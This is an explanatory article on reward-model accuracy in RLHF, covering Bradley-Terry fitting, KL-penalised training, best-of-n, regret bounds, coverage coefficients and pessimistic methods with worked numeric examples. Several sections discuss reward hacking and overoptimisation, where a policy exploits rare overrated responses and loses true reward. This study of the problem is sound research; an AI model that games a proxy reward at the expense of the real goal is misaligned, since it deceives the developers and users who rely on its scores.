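# The theory of reward-model accuracy in RLHF and how far experiments have tested it

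## What is reward-model accuracy, and what is it supposed to predict?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's opinions of their answers. Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but most people can pick the better of two. Developers use many such choices to build a reward model, a program that gives any answer a score, and then train the language model to produce answers that score well. OpenAI researchers used this method to train models that summarise Reddit posts (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020, *Learning to summarize from human feedback*). They later applied it to general requests and produced InstructGPT (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). Their labelers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

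The reward model only approximates what people want, so developers check it before they train a language model against it. They usually measure ranking accuracy, the share of human-compared answer pairs in which the reward model gives the higher score to the answer people chose. Developers tend to expect a more accurate reward model to produce a better language model, but it is hard to determine how reliable that prediction is.

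### From one comparison to a reward model

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use the prompt "Do you know who the South African president is?" from PRISM, a public dataset of human feedback, as an example. One language model answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 answered that it was Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update and advised checking a recent source. The person giving feedback preferred GPT-4's answer.

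To learn from that choice, developers assume that every response has a true reward, the score it would get if someone could measure the intended goal without error, and that people's choices follow the true reward with some noise. The standard description of the noise is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It makes the probability that a person prefers response $a$ to response $b$ depend only on the difference between their rewards:

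$$P(a \succ b) = \sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(a)-r(b))}}$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the two rewards are equal, the probability is 50%. If the reward for $a$ is higher by 1, the probability is $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 73%. A difference of 2 gives about 88%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%.

The reward model is usually a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. Training adjusts it to make people's choices as probable as possible under the formula, by minimising $-\log \sigma(r(\text{chosen}) - r(\text{rejected}))$ over all the pairs. If the Ramaphosa answer scores 1 point higher, the loss for that pair is 0.31. If the Zuma answer scores 1 point higher, the loss is 1.31. Ouyang and colleagues trained their reward model on about 33,000 prompts. Their contractors ranked four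 to nine responses per prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs.

Because the formula uses only the difference between two scores, comparisons cannot determine the absolute level of the scores. Adding 100 to the score of every response to a prompt would not change any of the probabilities. Developers therefore set the zero point by convention. For InstructGPT, it was the average score of answers the labelers had written themselves.

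### Training the policy

A language model assigns a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ to each possible response $y$ to a prompt $x$, and in reinforcement learning it is called the policy. The starting model, $\pi_0$, is the policy before reinforcement learning, usually already trained on examples of good answers. In each round of reinforcement learning, the policy produces responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) was the dominant algorithm in the early large systems.

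Left to itself, this loop can drive the policy towards strange text that happens to score well. Developers therefore charge the policy for moving away from the starting model. They measure the distance with the KL divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

The divergence is the average, over responses drawn from the trained policy, of the logarithm of how many times more probable each response has become. It is zero when the probabilities have not changed. If the starting model gave the Zuma and Ramaphosa answers 50% each and the trained policy gives them 10% and 90%, the divergence is 0.37.

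With $\hat r$ for the reward model, the training objective is the average over prompts of

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\hat r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

This is the expected score minus the KL penalty, and $\beta$ sets how strong the penalty is. Stiennon and colleagues used the penalty to keep the policy's responses varied and close to the kind of text on which the reward model trained. They also found that as the penalty weakened, light training against the reward model improved the summaries according to labelers, but heavier training made them worse, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preferences. This effect is called overoptimisation, and it is the main reason people worry about errors in the reward model.

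Liu and colleagues give the exact solution to this objective. The best policy multiplies each response's starting probability by $e^{\hat r/\beta}$, then rescales the results to sum to 1. In the earlier example, suppose the two answers start at 50% each and the Ramaphosa answer scores 1 higher. At $\beta = 1$ the best policy gives it a probability of 73%. At $\beta = 0.1$ the odds in its favour are about 22,000 to 1. If the reward model had scored the Zuma answer 1 higher instead, the same odds would favour the wrong answer.

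A reward model can also be used without training the policy. Best-of-n draws $n$ responses from the starting model, scores each with the reward model and keeps the top one. With four draws from the 50–50 model and a reward model that ranks the pair correctly, it returns the Ramaphosa answer 15 times in 16. Best-of-n changes the distribution of responses too, and *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that its KL divergence from the starting model is at most $\log n - (n-1)/n$. For $n = 4$ this bound is 0.64, and the actual divergence in the two-answer example is 0.46.

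### Two measures of error

The reward error on a response is the difference between the reward model's score and the true reward, $r^*$. A developer who wants one number for the whole reward model has to combine these errors somehow. Ranking accuracy, as Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, define it, is the share of pairs, drawn from some collection $\mathcal{D}$, that the reward model puts in the correct order:

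$$\mathrm{acc} = P_{(y,y') \sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\operatorname{sign}\big(\hat r(y) - \hat r(y')\big) = \operatorname{sign}\big(r^*(y) - r^*(y')\big)\Big]$$

Mean squared error averages the squared reward errors, so that it counts how far off the scores are and ignores whether the order survives:

$$\mathrm{MSE} = \mathbb{E}\big[(\hat r(y) - r^*(y))^2\big]$$

In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) name accuracy and squared error as standard measures. They explain that accuracy dominates in practice because it needs only people's choices, while squared error needs the true reward as a number. Squared error also depends on where the reward scale's zero is set, which is arbitrary. A reward model that is 100 too high everywhere has a very large squared error, even though the constant offset is harmless.

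Three responses are enough to show that the measures can give different results. In this example, responses A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and three invented reward models score them. Every row below averages 1, so a constant offset doesn't add to the errors.

| | A | B | C | Pairs in correct order | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 2 | 1 | 0 | | |
| "Close" | 1.8 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 3 of 3 | 0.02 |
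| "Flat" | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 3 of 3 | 0.54 |
| "Swapped" | 1.4 | 1.5 | 0.1 | 2 of 3 | 0.21 |

Close and Flat both have perfect ranking accuracy, but Flat's squared error is 27 times Close's. Swapped ranks A and B in the wrong order, yet its squared error is less than half of Flat's. Swapped's accuracy is 67% averaged over all the pairs, but it would be 100% on a test of only the pairs that include C and 0% on a test of only A against B.

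### An accuracy figure belongs to its test

The accuracy of a real reward model also depends on which pairs it is tested on. Stiennon and colleagues tested one 6.7-billion-parameter reward model on several sets of pairs. It agreed with labelers 66.5% of the time on summaries of news articles, a kind of text it had not trained on. When the pair was a summary and a version that a labeler had slightly improved, it picked the improved version 82.8% of the time. When the improvement made the summary shorter, it did so only 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for human evaluators, because it was biased towards longer summaries. When the pair was a summary and a copy with the roles of the people in the story swapped, it picked the correct summary 97.2% of the time.

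Accuracy also depends on the question format. In RewardBench 2, a benchmark from the Allen Institute for AI, most questions offer one correct response and three wrong ones, and the reward model must score the correct one highest. Guessing gets 25%, compared with 50% on pairs. A reward model that orders 90% of pairs correctly would pass only 73% of such questions if its mistakes were independent. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the top reward model averaged 84.1%, with scores ranging from 66.3% on following precise instructions to 98.4% on telling focused answers from off-topic ones.

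During policy training, the reward model scores only the policy's own responses to the training prompts. Razin and colleagues point out that accuracy on a benchmark can mislead if its prompts or responses are very different from those used in training. Theorists discuss a closely related problem called coverage, meaning how well the reward model's training data represent the responses another policy produces.

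Noise in the labels also limits how accurate a reward model can appear. Ouyang and colleagues reported that their InstructGPT reward models matched the choices of labelers whose data they were trained on 72.4% of the time, and those of other labelers 69.6% of the time. The labelers agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time. Suppose the labelers are interchangeable and choose independently. If every pair is equally hard, 72.6% agreement implies that each labeler picks the truly better response about 84% of the time, so a reward model that always preferred the better response would score 84%. If instead some pairs are obvious and labelers choose at random on the rest, that model would score only about 73%. These figures therefore can't show whether the InstructGPT reward models were close to the best possible score or more than ten points below it.

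### From reward error to regret

What a developer finally cares about is the policy. Write $J(\pi)$ for the true reward that a policy earns on average. Its regret is what it loses against the best policy one chooses to compare it with:

$$\mathrm{regret}(\pi) = J(\pi_{\text{best}}) - J(\pi)$$

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) measure regret against the best policy within a fixed KL divergence of the starting model. They divide the shortfall by the gap between the best and worst policies within that distance, so regret runs from 0 to 1. Nobody can find that best policy for a language model, so in their experiments they train a second policy directly on the reward treated as the truth, with identical settings, and report what fraction of its improvement the policy trained on the reward model achieves.

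The three invented reward models show why it is hard to infer regret from either measure of error. The starting model chooses A, B and C a third of the time each, which earns a true reward of 1. We compare each resulting policy with the one the same method would have produced using the true reward.

| | Ranking accuracy | Mean squared error | Regret, KL penalty with β = 1 | Regret, best-of-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
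| "Close" | 100% | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0 |
| "Flat" | 100% | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0 |
| "Swapped" | 67% | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.62 |

Best-of-4 depends only on the order of the scores, so ranking accuracy predicts its regret well here and squared error does not. Under the KL penalty, the sizes of the gaps between scores also matter, and Swapped now produces a better policy than Flat, even though it ranks one pair wrongly. Squared error predicts this result correctly, but that doesn't make it the better measure in general. Flat's scores are just the true rewards shrunk tenfold and shifted, so a developer who lowered $\beta$ to 0.1 would get exactly the policy that the true reward gives at $\beta = 1$. Flat does worse because it has low reward variance, meaning that its scores spread too little over the responses the policy is likely to produce. Neither accuracy nor squared error measures that spread.

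The question is what we can conclude about a policy from the measured error of the reward model it was trained on. Wen and colleagues describe this as the translation of reward-model error into policy regret. Researchers can study it with theorems or with measurements, which support different kinds of claims.

The best-of-n limit above needs unusually few assumptions. It covers every $n$ and every prompt, and can be trusted without running a language model. Results about regret assume more. Many assume that a single true reward exists and that people choose according to Bradley-Terry. Some also simplify the policy. Shang and colleagues prove their results for a policy that answers one prompt and learns from exact gradients, which take every possible response into account at each step, while real training uses only a sample. If an assumption fails for a real language model, the proof is still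 correct, but it no longer guarantees anything about that model. An experiment can't refute such a proof, but it can show that an assumption fails or that the guaranteed limit on regret is too loose to be useful.

The 72.4% accuracy measured for InstructGPT doesn't depend on a theory of how people choose, but it describes only certain reward models, a team of about 40 contractors and the prompts they saw. Regret is harder to measure because nobody observes the true reward. Wen and colleagues and Shang and colleagues both use a simulated judge, a second reward model whose scores they treat as the true reward. The regret they report is therefore measured against the judge, and it applies to people only to the extent that the judge's scores match their preferences.

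## When does a small reward error guarantee a good policy?

To bound a policy's regret, theorists often take the reward model's errors as given and work out how much true reward a policy can lose by training on that model. The derivation takes a few lines of algebra, and the result depends heavily on whether the errors are small on every response or only on average.

### Splitting regret

As before, $J(\pi)$ is the true reward a policy earns on average. Write $\hat J(\pi)$ for the average score the reward model gives the same responses, and $\hat\pi$ for the trained policy. Adding and subtracting the scores of both policies gives

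$$J(\pi_{\text{best}}) - J(\hat\pi) = \underbrace{J(\pi_{\text{best}}) - \hat J(\pi_{\text{best}})}_{\text{underrating}} + \underbrace{\hat J(\pi_{\text{best}}) - \hat J(\hat\pi)}_{\text{optimisation gap}} + \underbrace{\hat J(\hat\pi) - J(\hat\pi)}_{\text{overrating}}$$

Underrating is how far the reward model scores the best policy's responses below their true reward, and overrating is how far it scores the trained policy's responses above their true reward. The optimisation gap is the best policy's score on the reward model minus the trained policy's score. The gap is zero or negative if training has found the highest-scoring policy available.

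The "Swapped" reward model from the previous section, an easy test case, scored response A at 1.4 and response B at 1.5, although their true rewards were 2 and 1. A policy that always picks the higher-scoring response picks B and loses 1 point of true reward. That loss is the 0.6 by which the model underrated A, plus the 0.5 by which it overrated B, minus the 0.1 by which it scored B above A.

Adding 100 to every score would lower the underrating by 100 and raise the overrating by 100, so a constant offset still does no harm. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) removes the offset by subtracting from each response's score the score of a second response drawn from the starting model, then comparing these differences rather than the raw scores.

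### Small errors on every response

If every score is within $\varepsilon$ of the true reward, the reward model underrates the best response by at most $\varepsilon$ and overrates the response the policy gives by at most $\varepsilon$. A fully optimised policy therefore has a regret of at most $2\varepsilon$. No smaller limit holds in general. For example, if two responses have true rewards of 0.6 and 0.4 and the reward model scores both at 0.5, the error on each is 0.1. A policy that always gives the worse response still maximises the score, but its regret is 0.2.

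*PoEM* (Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba, 2026) proves the same limit for training with a KL penalty. The paper is about predicting the result of reinforcement learning on a new reward by combining policies trained on other rewards, but the proof applies to any two rewards that differ by at most $\varepsilon$, apart from an offset for each prompt. Replacing one reward with the other changes any policy's value by at most $\varepsilon$. The proof does this once for the best policy and once for the trained policy, for a total of $2\varepsilon$.

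The KL divergence between the policies that the two rewards produce is also bounded, which implies a loss of at most $\varepsilon^2/(2\beta)$. With $\varepsilon = 0.02$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the simple bound is 0.04 and this one is 0.002. The second bound is smaller because the penalty keeps the policy's probability spread over many responses, so a small reward error changes their probabilities slightly instead of switching the policy from one response to another.

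Both results count the KL penalty as part of the goal. For a developer who cares only about true reward, the optimisation gap can be positive, because training gives up some score to keep the policy near the starting model. The gap is at most $\beta$ times the best policy's KL divergence from that model. At $\beta = 0.05$, comparison with a policy at a divergence of 2 adds at most 0.1 to the limit.

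The guarantee requires the error to be small everywhere, which nobody can check directly. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are about $10^{470}$ possible responses of 100 tokens. There is also reason to think the condition is false. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) studies reward hacking, in which a policy scores well on a substitute reward but badly on the real goal. It reports that in many realistic cases the substitute and true rewards differ by arbitrarily large amounts somewhere.

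Laidlaw and colleagues give the example of a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars help to regulate the flow. Average vehicle speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes while the cars drive the way people do, but the correlation breaks down once a policy is trained to maximise speed. They therefore require the proxy reward to correlate with the true reward only on the behaviour of some base policy, which in RLHF is the starting model. A reward model can meet that requirement and still be badly wrong about responses that the starting model almost never gives.

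### Small errors on average

Several recent proofs start from an average error, which developers can hope to estimate. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) uses the mean squared error on the starting model's responses to a prompt. Training the reward model on such responses, which is standard practice, tends to keep this error low.

The trained policy gives different responses, so the average has to carry over from one policy to the other. Write $\Delta(y) = |\hat r(y) - r^*(y)|$ for the size of the error on response $y$. Then for any policy $\pi$,

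$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\Delta] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\!\left[\frac{\pi}{\pi_0}\,\Delta\right] \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\!\left[\Big(\frac{\pi}{\pi_0}\Big)^2\right]}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\Delta^2]} = \sqrt{C^{\pi}\cdot \mathrm{MSE}}$$

The equality on the left only reweights the responses, so one that $\pi$ gives ten times as often as the starting model counts ten times as much. The inequality is Cauchy-Schwarz, by which the average of a product is at most the product of the two root mean squares. $C^{\pi}$ is the coverage coefficient, the mean squared ratio between the policy's probabilities and those of the model that produced the data.

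The coefficient is 1 for a policy identical to the starting model. For the policy that went from 50–50 to 10–90 on the Zuma and Ramaphosa answers, it is 1.64. A policy that always gives the same response, which the starting model gave 1% of the time, has a coefficient of 100. If the starting model solves a maths problem 20% of the time, a policy that keeps only the correct answers, in their original proportions, has a coefficient of 5.

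Applying the inequality to both policies gives a limit on regret when the optimisation gap is zero or negative:

$$\mathrm{regret}(\hat\pi) \le \sqrt{C^{\pi_{\text{best}}}\cdot \mathrm{MSE}} + \sqrt{C^{\hat\pi}\cdot \mathrm{MSE}}$$

If rewards range from 0 to 1 and the mean squared error is 0.01, a typical error is about 0.1. A best policy with a coefficient of 4 contributes at most 0.2. A trained policy with a coefficient of 100 contributes up to 1, which is the entire scale, so the guarantee is empty.

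For language models, the coefficient can far exceed 100, because the probability ratios multiply from token to token. If training makes each of 200 tokens just 5% more probable, the whole response becomes about 17,000 times more probable. The coefficient is at least $e^{\mathrm{KL}}$, where KL is the policy's divergence from the starting model, so at a divergence of 10 it is at least 22,000. Guaranteeing an average error of at most 0.1 with this bound would then require a mean squared error below 0.0000005. The policy may still perform well, because the bound must cover the case where errors are concentrated on the responses that training made more probable, and real errors may be elsewhere.

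Any guarantee based only on mean squared error must depend on coverage. Huang, Block and colleagues prove this for all methods that use a reward model to choose responses, however much computation they use. For any such method, and any value $C$ from 16 up to the largest possible, they construct a true reward and a reward model with the stated squared error. The method's regret is then at least $\tfrac14\sqrt{C\cdot \mathrm{MSE}}$ against some policy whose coefficient is at most $C$. A much better guarantee would need more information about where the errors are. They also remark that squared error may not be the tightest measure to use.

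### Training looks for overrated responses

The best policy depends only on the true reward, but the trained policy also depends on the reward model's errors. Training favors responses that score highly, whether they do so because they are good or because the reward model overrates them.

Random errors in a reward model can be enough to make a policy choose a worse response. Suppose a prompt has 1,000 possible responses, of which 999 have a true reward of 0.5 and one has 0.7. The reward model adds an independent random error to each, normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1. Although the errors average out to about zero, the highest score among the 999 ordinary responses is about 0.82, and the good response scores highest only about 12% of the time. The rest of the time, a policy that picks the highest score chooses an ordinary response whose score is more than 0.2 too high.

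A guarantee is also harder to prove because the trained policy's coverage coefficient is unknown until training ends. Huang, Zhan and colleagues explain that a method that only maximises the score needs good coverage of every policy that training might produce. Methods that use pessimism, lowering the estimated reward of responses that are scarce in the data, need good coverage only of the policy they are compared with.

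In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) had already proved that average accuracy does not guarantee a good policy. In their model, the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the response. As comparisons accumulate, the error in the learned weights, measured on the kinds of pairs in the data, shrinks towards zero. But in some cases, the policy that always picks the top-scoring response has an expected regret of at least 0.1, however many comparisons the reward model was trained on.

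Huang, Zhan and colleagues later built an example with four responses that shows how this can happen. Half the time, the starting model gives a safe response with a true reward of 0.5. Two rare responses, one excellent (true reward 1) and one worthless (true reward 0), each have probability $1/(2n)$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons in the data. A fourth response, also worthless, takes up the remaining probability. For large $n$, there is about a 14% chance that neither rare response appears in any comparison. The correct reward model and one that swaps the rare responses' rewards then fit the data equally well. If training returns the swapped one, the KL-penalised optimum for $n = 1{,}000$ and $\beta = 0.05$ gives the worthless rare response about 96% of the time.

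### One bad response in ten thousand

We can follow every quantity in the inequality using a similar case with fixed numbers. The starting model gives one bad response with probability 0.0001. This response has a true reward of 0, but the reward model scores it at 1. All other responses have true rewards and scores very near 0.5, and the reward model ranks them correctly relative to one another.

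This reward model is excellent by the usual measures. About one random pair in 5,000 contains the bad response, so its ranking accuracy is about 99.98%. Its mean squared error is 0.0001.

The bad response scores 0.5 higher than the others, so at $\beta = 0.1$ the KL-penalised optimum multiplies its odds by $e^{0.5/0.1} = e^{5}$, or about 148, and raises its probability to about 1.5%. At $\beta = 0.05$ the factor is $e^{10}$, about 22,000, and the probability is about 69%.

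| $\beta$ | Probability of the bad response | Coverage coefficient | Limit on the average error | Actual average error | True reward earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.12% | 1.01 | 0.010 | 0.001 | 0.499 |
| 0.1 | 1.5% | 3.1 | 0.018 | 0.015 | 0.493 |
| 0.05 | 69% | about 4,700 | 0.688 | 0.688 | 0.156 |

The starting model earned 0.500, so training at $\beta = 0.05$ cut the true reward by more than two thirds. A developer who saw only the results at 0.2 and 0.1 would have little reason to expect this. The probability of the bad response reaches 50% at a $\beta$ of about 0.054, and with a slightly weaker penalty the model gives that response almost every time.

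At $\beta = 0.05$ the inequality is practically an equality. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality becomes an equality when the probability ratio is proportional to the size of the error. That is nearly true here, since the ratio is about 6,900 on the one response with an error of 1 and about 0.3 on the responses with almost no error. Ordinary KL-penalised training can therefore produce the theorem's worst case if the reward model happens to have errors like these.

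The regret is about half the average error. A policy that never gave the bad response would earn 0.5, so the trained policy's regret is 0.34. The reward model overrates the trained policy by 0.69, but it scores that policy at 0.84 and the better one at 0.5. The optimisation gap is therefore −0.34, which offsets about half of the overrating. A bound that treats the gap as zero would be about twice the actual regret here, even with the exact coverage coefficient.

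Ranking accuracy also depends on which model the pairs are drawn from. About 43% of pairs from the trained policy at $\beta = 0.05$ contain the bad response and an ordinary one, and the reward model ranks all of these pairs incorrectly. It made that mistake on only one in 5,000 pairs from the starting model.

### The same response under best-of-n

Best-of-n picks the bad response whenever it is among the draws, because no other response scores as highly. This happens 0.16% of the time with 16 draws, 9.5% with 1,000, and 63% with 10,000.

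The coverage coefficient is at most $n$ here because no probability ratio can exceed $n$. A response can win only if it is among the $n$ draws, and the chance of that is at most $n$ times its starting probability. The average error is therefore at most $\sqrt{n\cdot \mathrm{MSE}}$. In the example, this bound is 0.04, 0.32 and 1 for the three values of $n$, while the actual errors are 0.002, 0.095 and 0.63. The bound is loose for small $n$ but within a factor of two of the actual error for the largest.

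Huang, Block and colleagues prove an upper bound on the regret of best-of-n that includes the same $\sqrt{n\cdot \mathrm{MSE}}$ term. The bound's other term falls roughly in proportion to $C^{\pi_{\text{best}}}/n$, since more draws are likelier to include a good response. A developer therefore has to choose an $n$ large enough to find good responses but small enough to miss most of the rare overrated ones. They also construct cases in which regret grows in proportion to $\sqrt{n\cdot \mathrm{MSE}}$, apart from logarithmic factors. Even with the ideal $n$, their general guarantee shrinks only with the cube root of the MSE. For an MSE of 0.0001, leaving out coverage and constants, the cube root is 0.046, while the square root in their lower bound is 0.01.

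Heavy selection lowered accuracy in one of their experiments. They used GSM8K, a set of elementary school maths problems, where the true reward is whether the final answer is correct. For each problem, they drew 8,192 responses from Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, and kept the one that scored highest. With OASST, a reward model of 1.4 billion parameters, accuracy fell by 5.6% compared with no selection. Three larger reward models raised it by 4% to 13% with the same number of draws. Whether a large $n$ does harm therefore depends on the reward model, and $\sqrt{n\cdot \mathrm{MSE}}$ is a ceiling that a given reward model may stay well below.

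### Finding out whether the guarantee applies

To use the inequality, a developer needs values for the coverage coefficient and the squared error. The trained policy's coefficient is easier to estimate than the error. Developers can compute the probability that a language model gives any response, so they can sample responses from the trained policy, divide its probability for each one by the starting model's, and average the ratios. The average can be unreliable if a few huge ratios dominate it.

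When the probabilities can't be computed directly, *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) uses sampled behaviour to estimate the chi-squared divergence, which is the coverage coefficient up to a shift and a rescaling. In environments with discrete states and actions, it counts how often each occurs. Otherwise, it trains a discriminator to tell the two policies' behaviour apart and derives the ratio of their probabilities from the discriminator's output.

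The squared error is harder to measure because it requires the true reward, and a test set can badly underestimate it. In the example, a test set of 1,000 pairs drawn from the starting model has an 18% chance of containing the bad response. If it doesn't, the measured accuracy is 100% and the measured squared error is practically zero. For a single prompt, a 95% chance of including the bad response at least once requires about 30,000 responses.

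Testing the reward model on the trained policy's responses is far more efficient. At $\beta = 0.05$ the bad response makes up most of what the policy produces, so people would notice it after reading a handful of samples. Hamidieh and colleagues recommend the same test because they show that, when errors are moderate, the damage to a KL-penalised policy depends mainly on how much the error varies over that policy's own responses. They add that the sample can miss a response the policy gives only occasionally, even if its error is large enough to cause most of the damage. The test also comes after training, so it can't replace a prediction made from the reward model alone.

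It may be possible to avoid the enormous coefficients if reward models' errors follow regular patterns. *Beyond RLHF* (2025) uses a different coefficient, which compares the squared error on the target policy's responses with the squared error on the data. It takes the worst case only over the errors that the chosen class of models can make. Suppose a reward model's only possible error is a fixed bonus per word. Half the responses in the data have 150 words and half have 250, and the target policy writes 300. The data contain no 300-word responses, so the probability ratio is infinite. But the target policy's responses are 100 words from the data's average length of 200, while the responses in the data are 50 words from it. Measured from that average, the undeserved bonus is therefore only twice as large on the target policy's responses, and the squared error is four times as large.

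An ordinary test set would reveal a length bias of this kind but not an isolated mistake like the bad response. The bias would have a fairly predictable effect on a new policy, while the isolated mistake could have almost any effect. Reward models could have both kinds of error, and only measurements on real ones can establish how much of each they have.

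## How much preference data do the guarantees need, and of what kind?

The limits on regret above take the reward model's error as given. Developers can't set that error directly, but they can decide how many comparisons to collect and which responses people compare. Statistical theorists derive the reward model's error from those comparisons, and then the policy's regret. In most of these results, the error is proportional to the inverse square root of the number of comparisons, so halving it takes four times as many. The policy's regret falls at the same rate only if people compare the right responses.

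### Fitting a reward to comparisons

Zhu and colleagues assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features of the prompt and response:

$$r^*(x,y) = \theta^{*\top}\phi(x,y)$$

In a language model, the features $\phi$ are usually the numbers the network computes just before its last layer. Fitting the reward model then means finding the weights $\hat\theta$ of a new last layer. (For InstructGPT, OpenAI also trained the rest of the network, a case this theory doesn't cover.) The theory assumes that people choose according to the Bradley-Terry model, and fitting picks the $\hat\theta$ that makes their $n$ choices most probable.

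Write $x_i$ for the difference between the features of the two responses in pair $i$. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big((\hat\theta-\theta^*)^\top x_i\big)^2}\;\le\;\frac{C}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

The left side is the typical error in the predicted reward gap, averaged over the pairs that people compared. The theorem doesn't give a value for the constant $C$, so the formula shows how the data requirement grows but not how many comparisons are needed.

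In the proof, the fitting loss is like a bowl whose lowest point would be at the true weights if the share of people choosing each response exactly matched the Bradley-Terry probabilities. In a finite sample, the shares differ from those probabilities by chance, which tilts the bowl. Each of the $d$ directions adds about $1/n$ to the squared size of the tilt, which is where $\sqrt{d/n}$ comes from. A given tilt moves the lowest point less when the bowl curves more steeply, and $\gamma$ is its least curvature in the directions the data cover.

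$\gamma$ is the slope of the logistic function at the largest reward gap the model allows. The slope is 0.105 at a gap of 2 and 0.0066 at a gap of 5. The number of comparisons needed is proportional to $1/\gamma^2$, so allowing gaps of up to 5 instead of 2 multiplies it by about 250. People choose the better response 99.3% of the time when the gap is 5 and 99.8% of the time when it is 6, so telling these gaps apart takes a great many comparisons.

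### One unlucky comparison

Zhu and colleagues use four responses to prove that a small average error doesn't guarantee a good policy. They describe the responses only as vectors, so suppose, for illustration, that one feature records whether a response cites an invented source (true weight −1) and the other records whether it opens with a greeting (true weight 0.1).

| Response | True reward | Fitted score after the unlucky choice |
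|---|---|---|
| Invented source and greeting | −0.9 | 1.46 |
| Invented source only | −1.0 | 1.36 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Greeting only | 0.1 | 0.10 |

All but one of the $n$ comparisons are between the two responses with an invented source, which differ only in the greeting, so these comparisons measure the greeting's weight. People prefer the response with the greeting 52.5% of the time, and the fitted weight settles near 0.1.

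The remaining comparison, between "invented source only" and "neither", is the only evidence about invented sources. The person picks the invented source, the worse response, 27% of the time. When this happens, the fitting procedure makes that single choice as probable as it can by raising the weight on invented sources to the limit that the theory sets on the size of the weights, about 1.36 for large $n$. A greedy policy, which always gives the top-scoring response, then produces an invented source and a greeting, and its regret is 1.

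For large $n$, the expected regret is therefore about 0.27. The theorem gives only 0.1 because its proof uses rougher estimates. The theorem is stated for every $n$ above 1, but one step of the proof holds only for $n$ above 500.

A million more comparisons of the common pair would add no information about invented sources. At $n = 10{,}000$, the fitted weight on invented sources is still wrong by 2.36. But this mistake affects only one compared pair in 10,000, so it adds only about 0.024 to the typical error. The theorem about fitting still holds, and the reward model correctly ranks about 99.99% of pairs like those in the data.

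A few comparisons between pairs that differ only in the invented source would fix the problem. If people compared "invented source only" with "neither" 21 times, the chance of a majority favouring the invented source would be about 1%. They could also compare "invented source and greeting" with "greeting only". Zhu and colleagues point out that developers who can still collect data could look for the pairs whose feature difference is least covered by past comparisons. Here, they would pick one of these two pairs first.

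### Pessimism

Developers who have to work with the data they have can change how they use the reward model. The pessimistic method of Zhu and colleagues begins with the same fitted weights. It then gathers all the weights that are close enough to the fitted ones to satisfy the error limit above, a collection that contains the true weights with probability at least $1-\delta$. It values each policy at the lowest reward that any of these weights would give it and chooses the policy with the highest such value. For weighted sums, the pessimistic value has a simple form:

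$$\hat J_{\text{pess}}(\pi) = \hat\theta^\top\bar\phi_\pi - f\,\big\|\Sigma^{-1/2}\,\bar\phi_\pi\big\|$$

Here $\bar\phi_\pi$ is the average of the policy's features, measured relative to a reference response because comparisons determine only differences in reward. The error limit is $f$, and $\Sigma$ is the average of $x_i x_i^\top$ over the data. The term after $f$ measures coverage and is large if the policy differs from the reference in a direction that few comparisons cover.

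If "neither" is the reference in the example and $n = 10{,}000$, the coverage term is about 1 for "greeting only" and about 100 for both responses with an invented source. In general, the term for those two responses is about $\sqrt n$. Since $f$ shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$, the penalty on the greeting falls towards zero as $n$ grows, but the penalty on invented sources does not shrink. With little data, the pessimistic policy gives the plain response and loses 0.1. With an ordinary 95% confidence interval, it would typically add the greeting after about 1,500 comparisons.

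The proof uses the same split of regret into underrating, overrating and optimisation gap as before. If the true weights are in the collection, a policy's pessimistic value can't exceed its true reward, so there is no overrating. The chosen policy has the highest pessimistic value, so the optimisation gap is zero or negative. Only the underrating of the best policy is left:

$$\mathrm{regret} \le \frac{2C}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{n}}\;\big\|\Sigma^{-1/2}\,\bar\phi_{\text{best}}\big\|$$

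The number of comparisons needed to reach a given regret therefore grows in proportion to $d$ and to the square of the best policy's coverage term. Zhu and colleagues also prove that, in general, no method can improve on this dependence on $d$, $n$ and coverage by more than a constant factor.

A similar bound for the greedy policy would also contain the coverage term of whichever policy scores highest under the fitted reward. In the example, that term is 100, and multiplying it by the typical error of 0.024 gives 2.4, which is more than the whole range of true rewards. Greedy training therefore needs data that cover every policy it might select, while pessimistic training needs data that cover only one good policy.

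Preference data can cover a policy even if they include none of its responses. In the example, the best response, "greeting only", appears in none of the comparisons. The data still cover it because they include thousands of comparisons between two bad responses that differ in the greeting.

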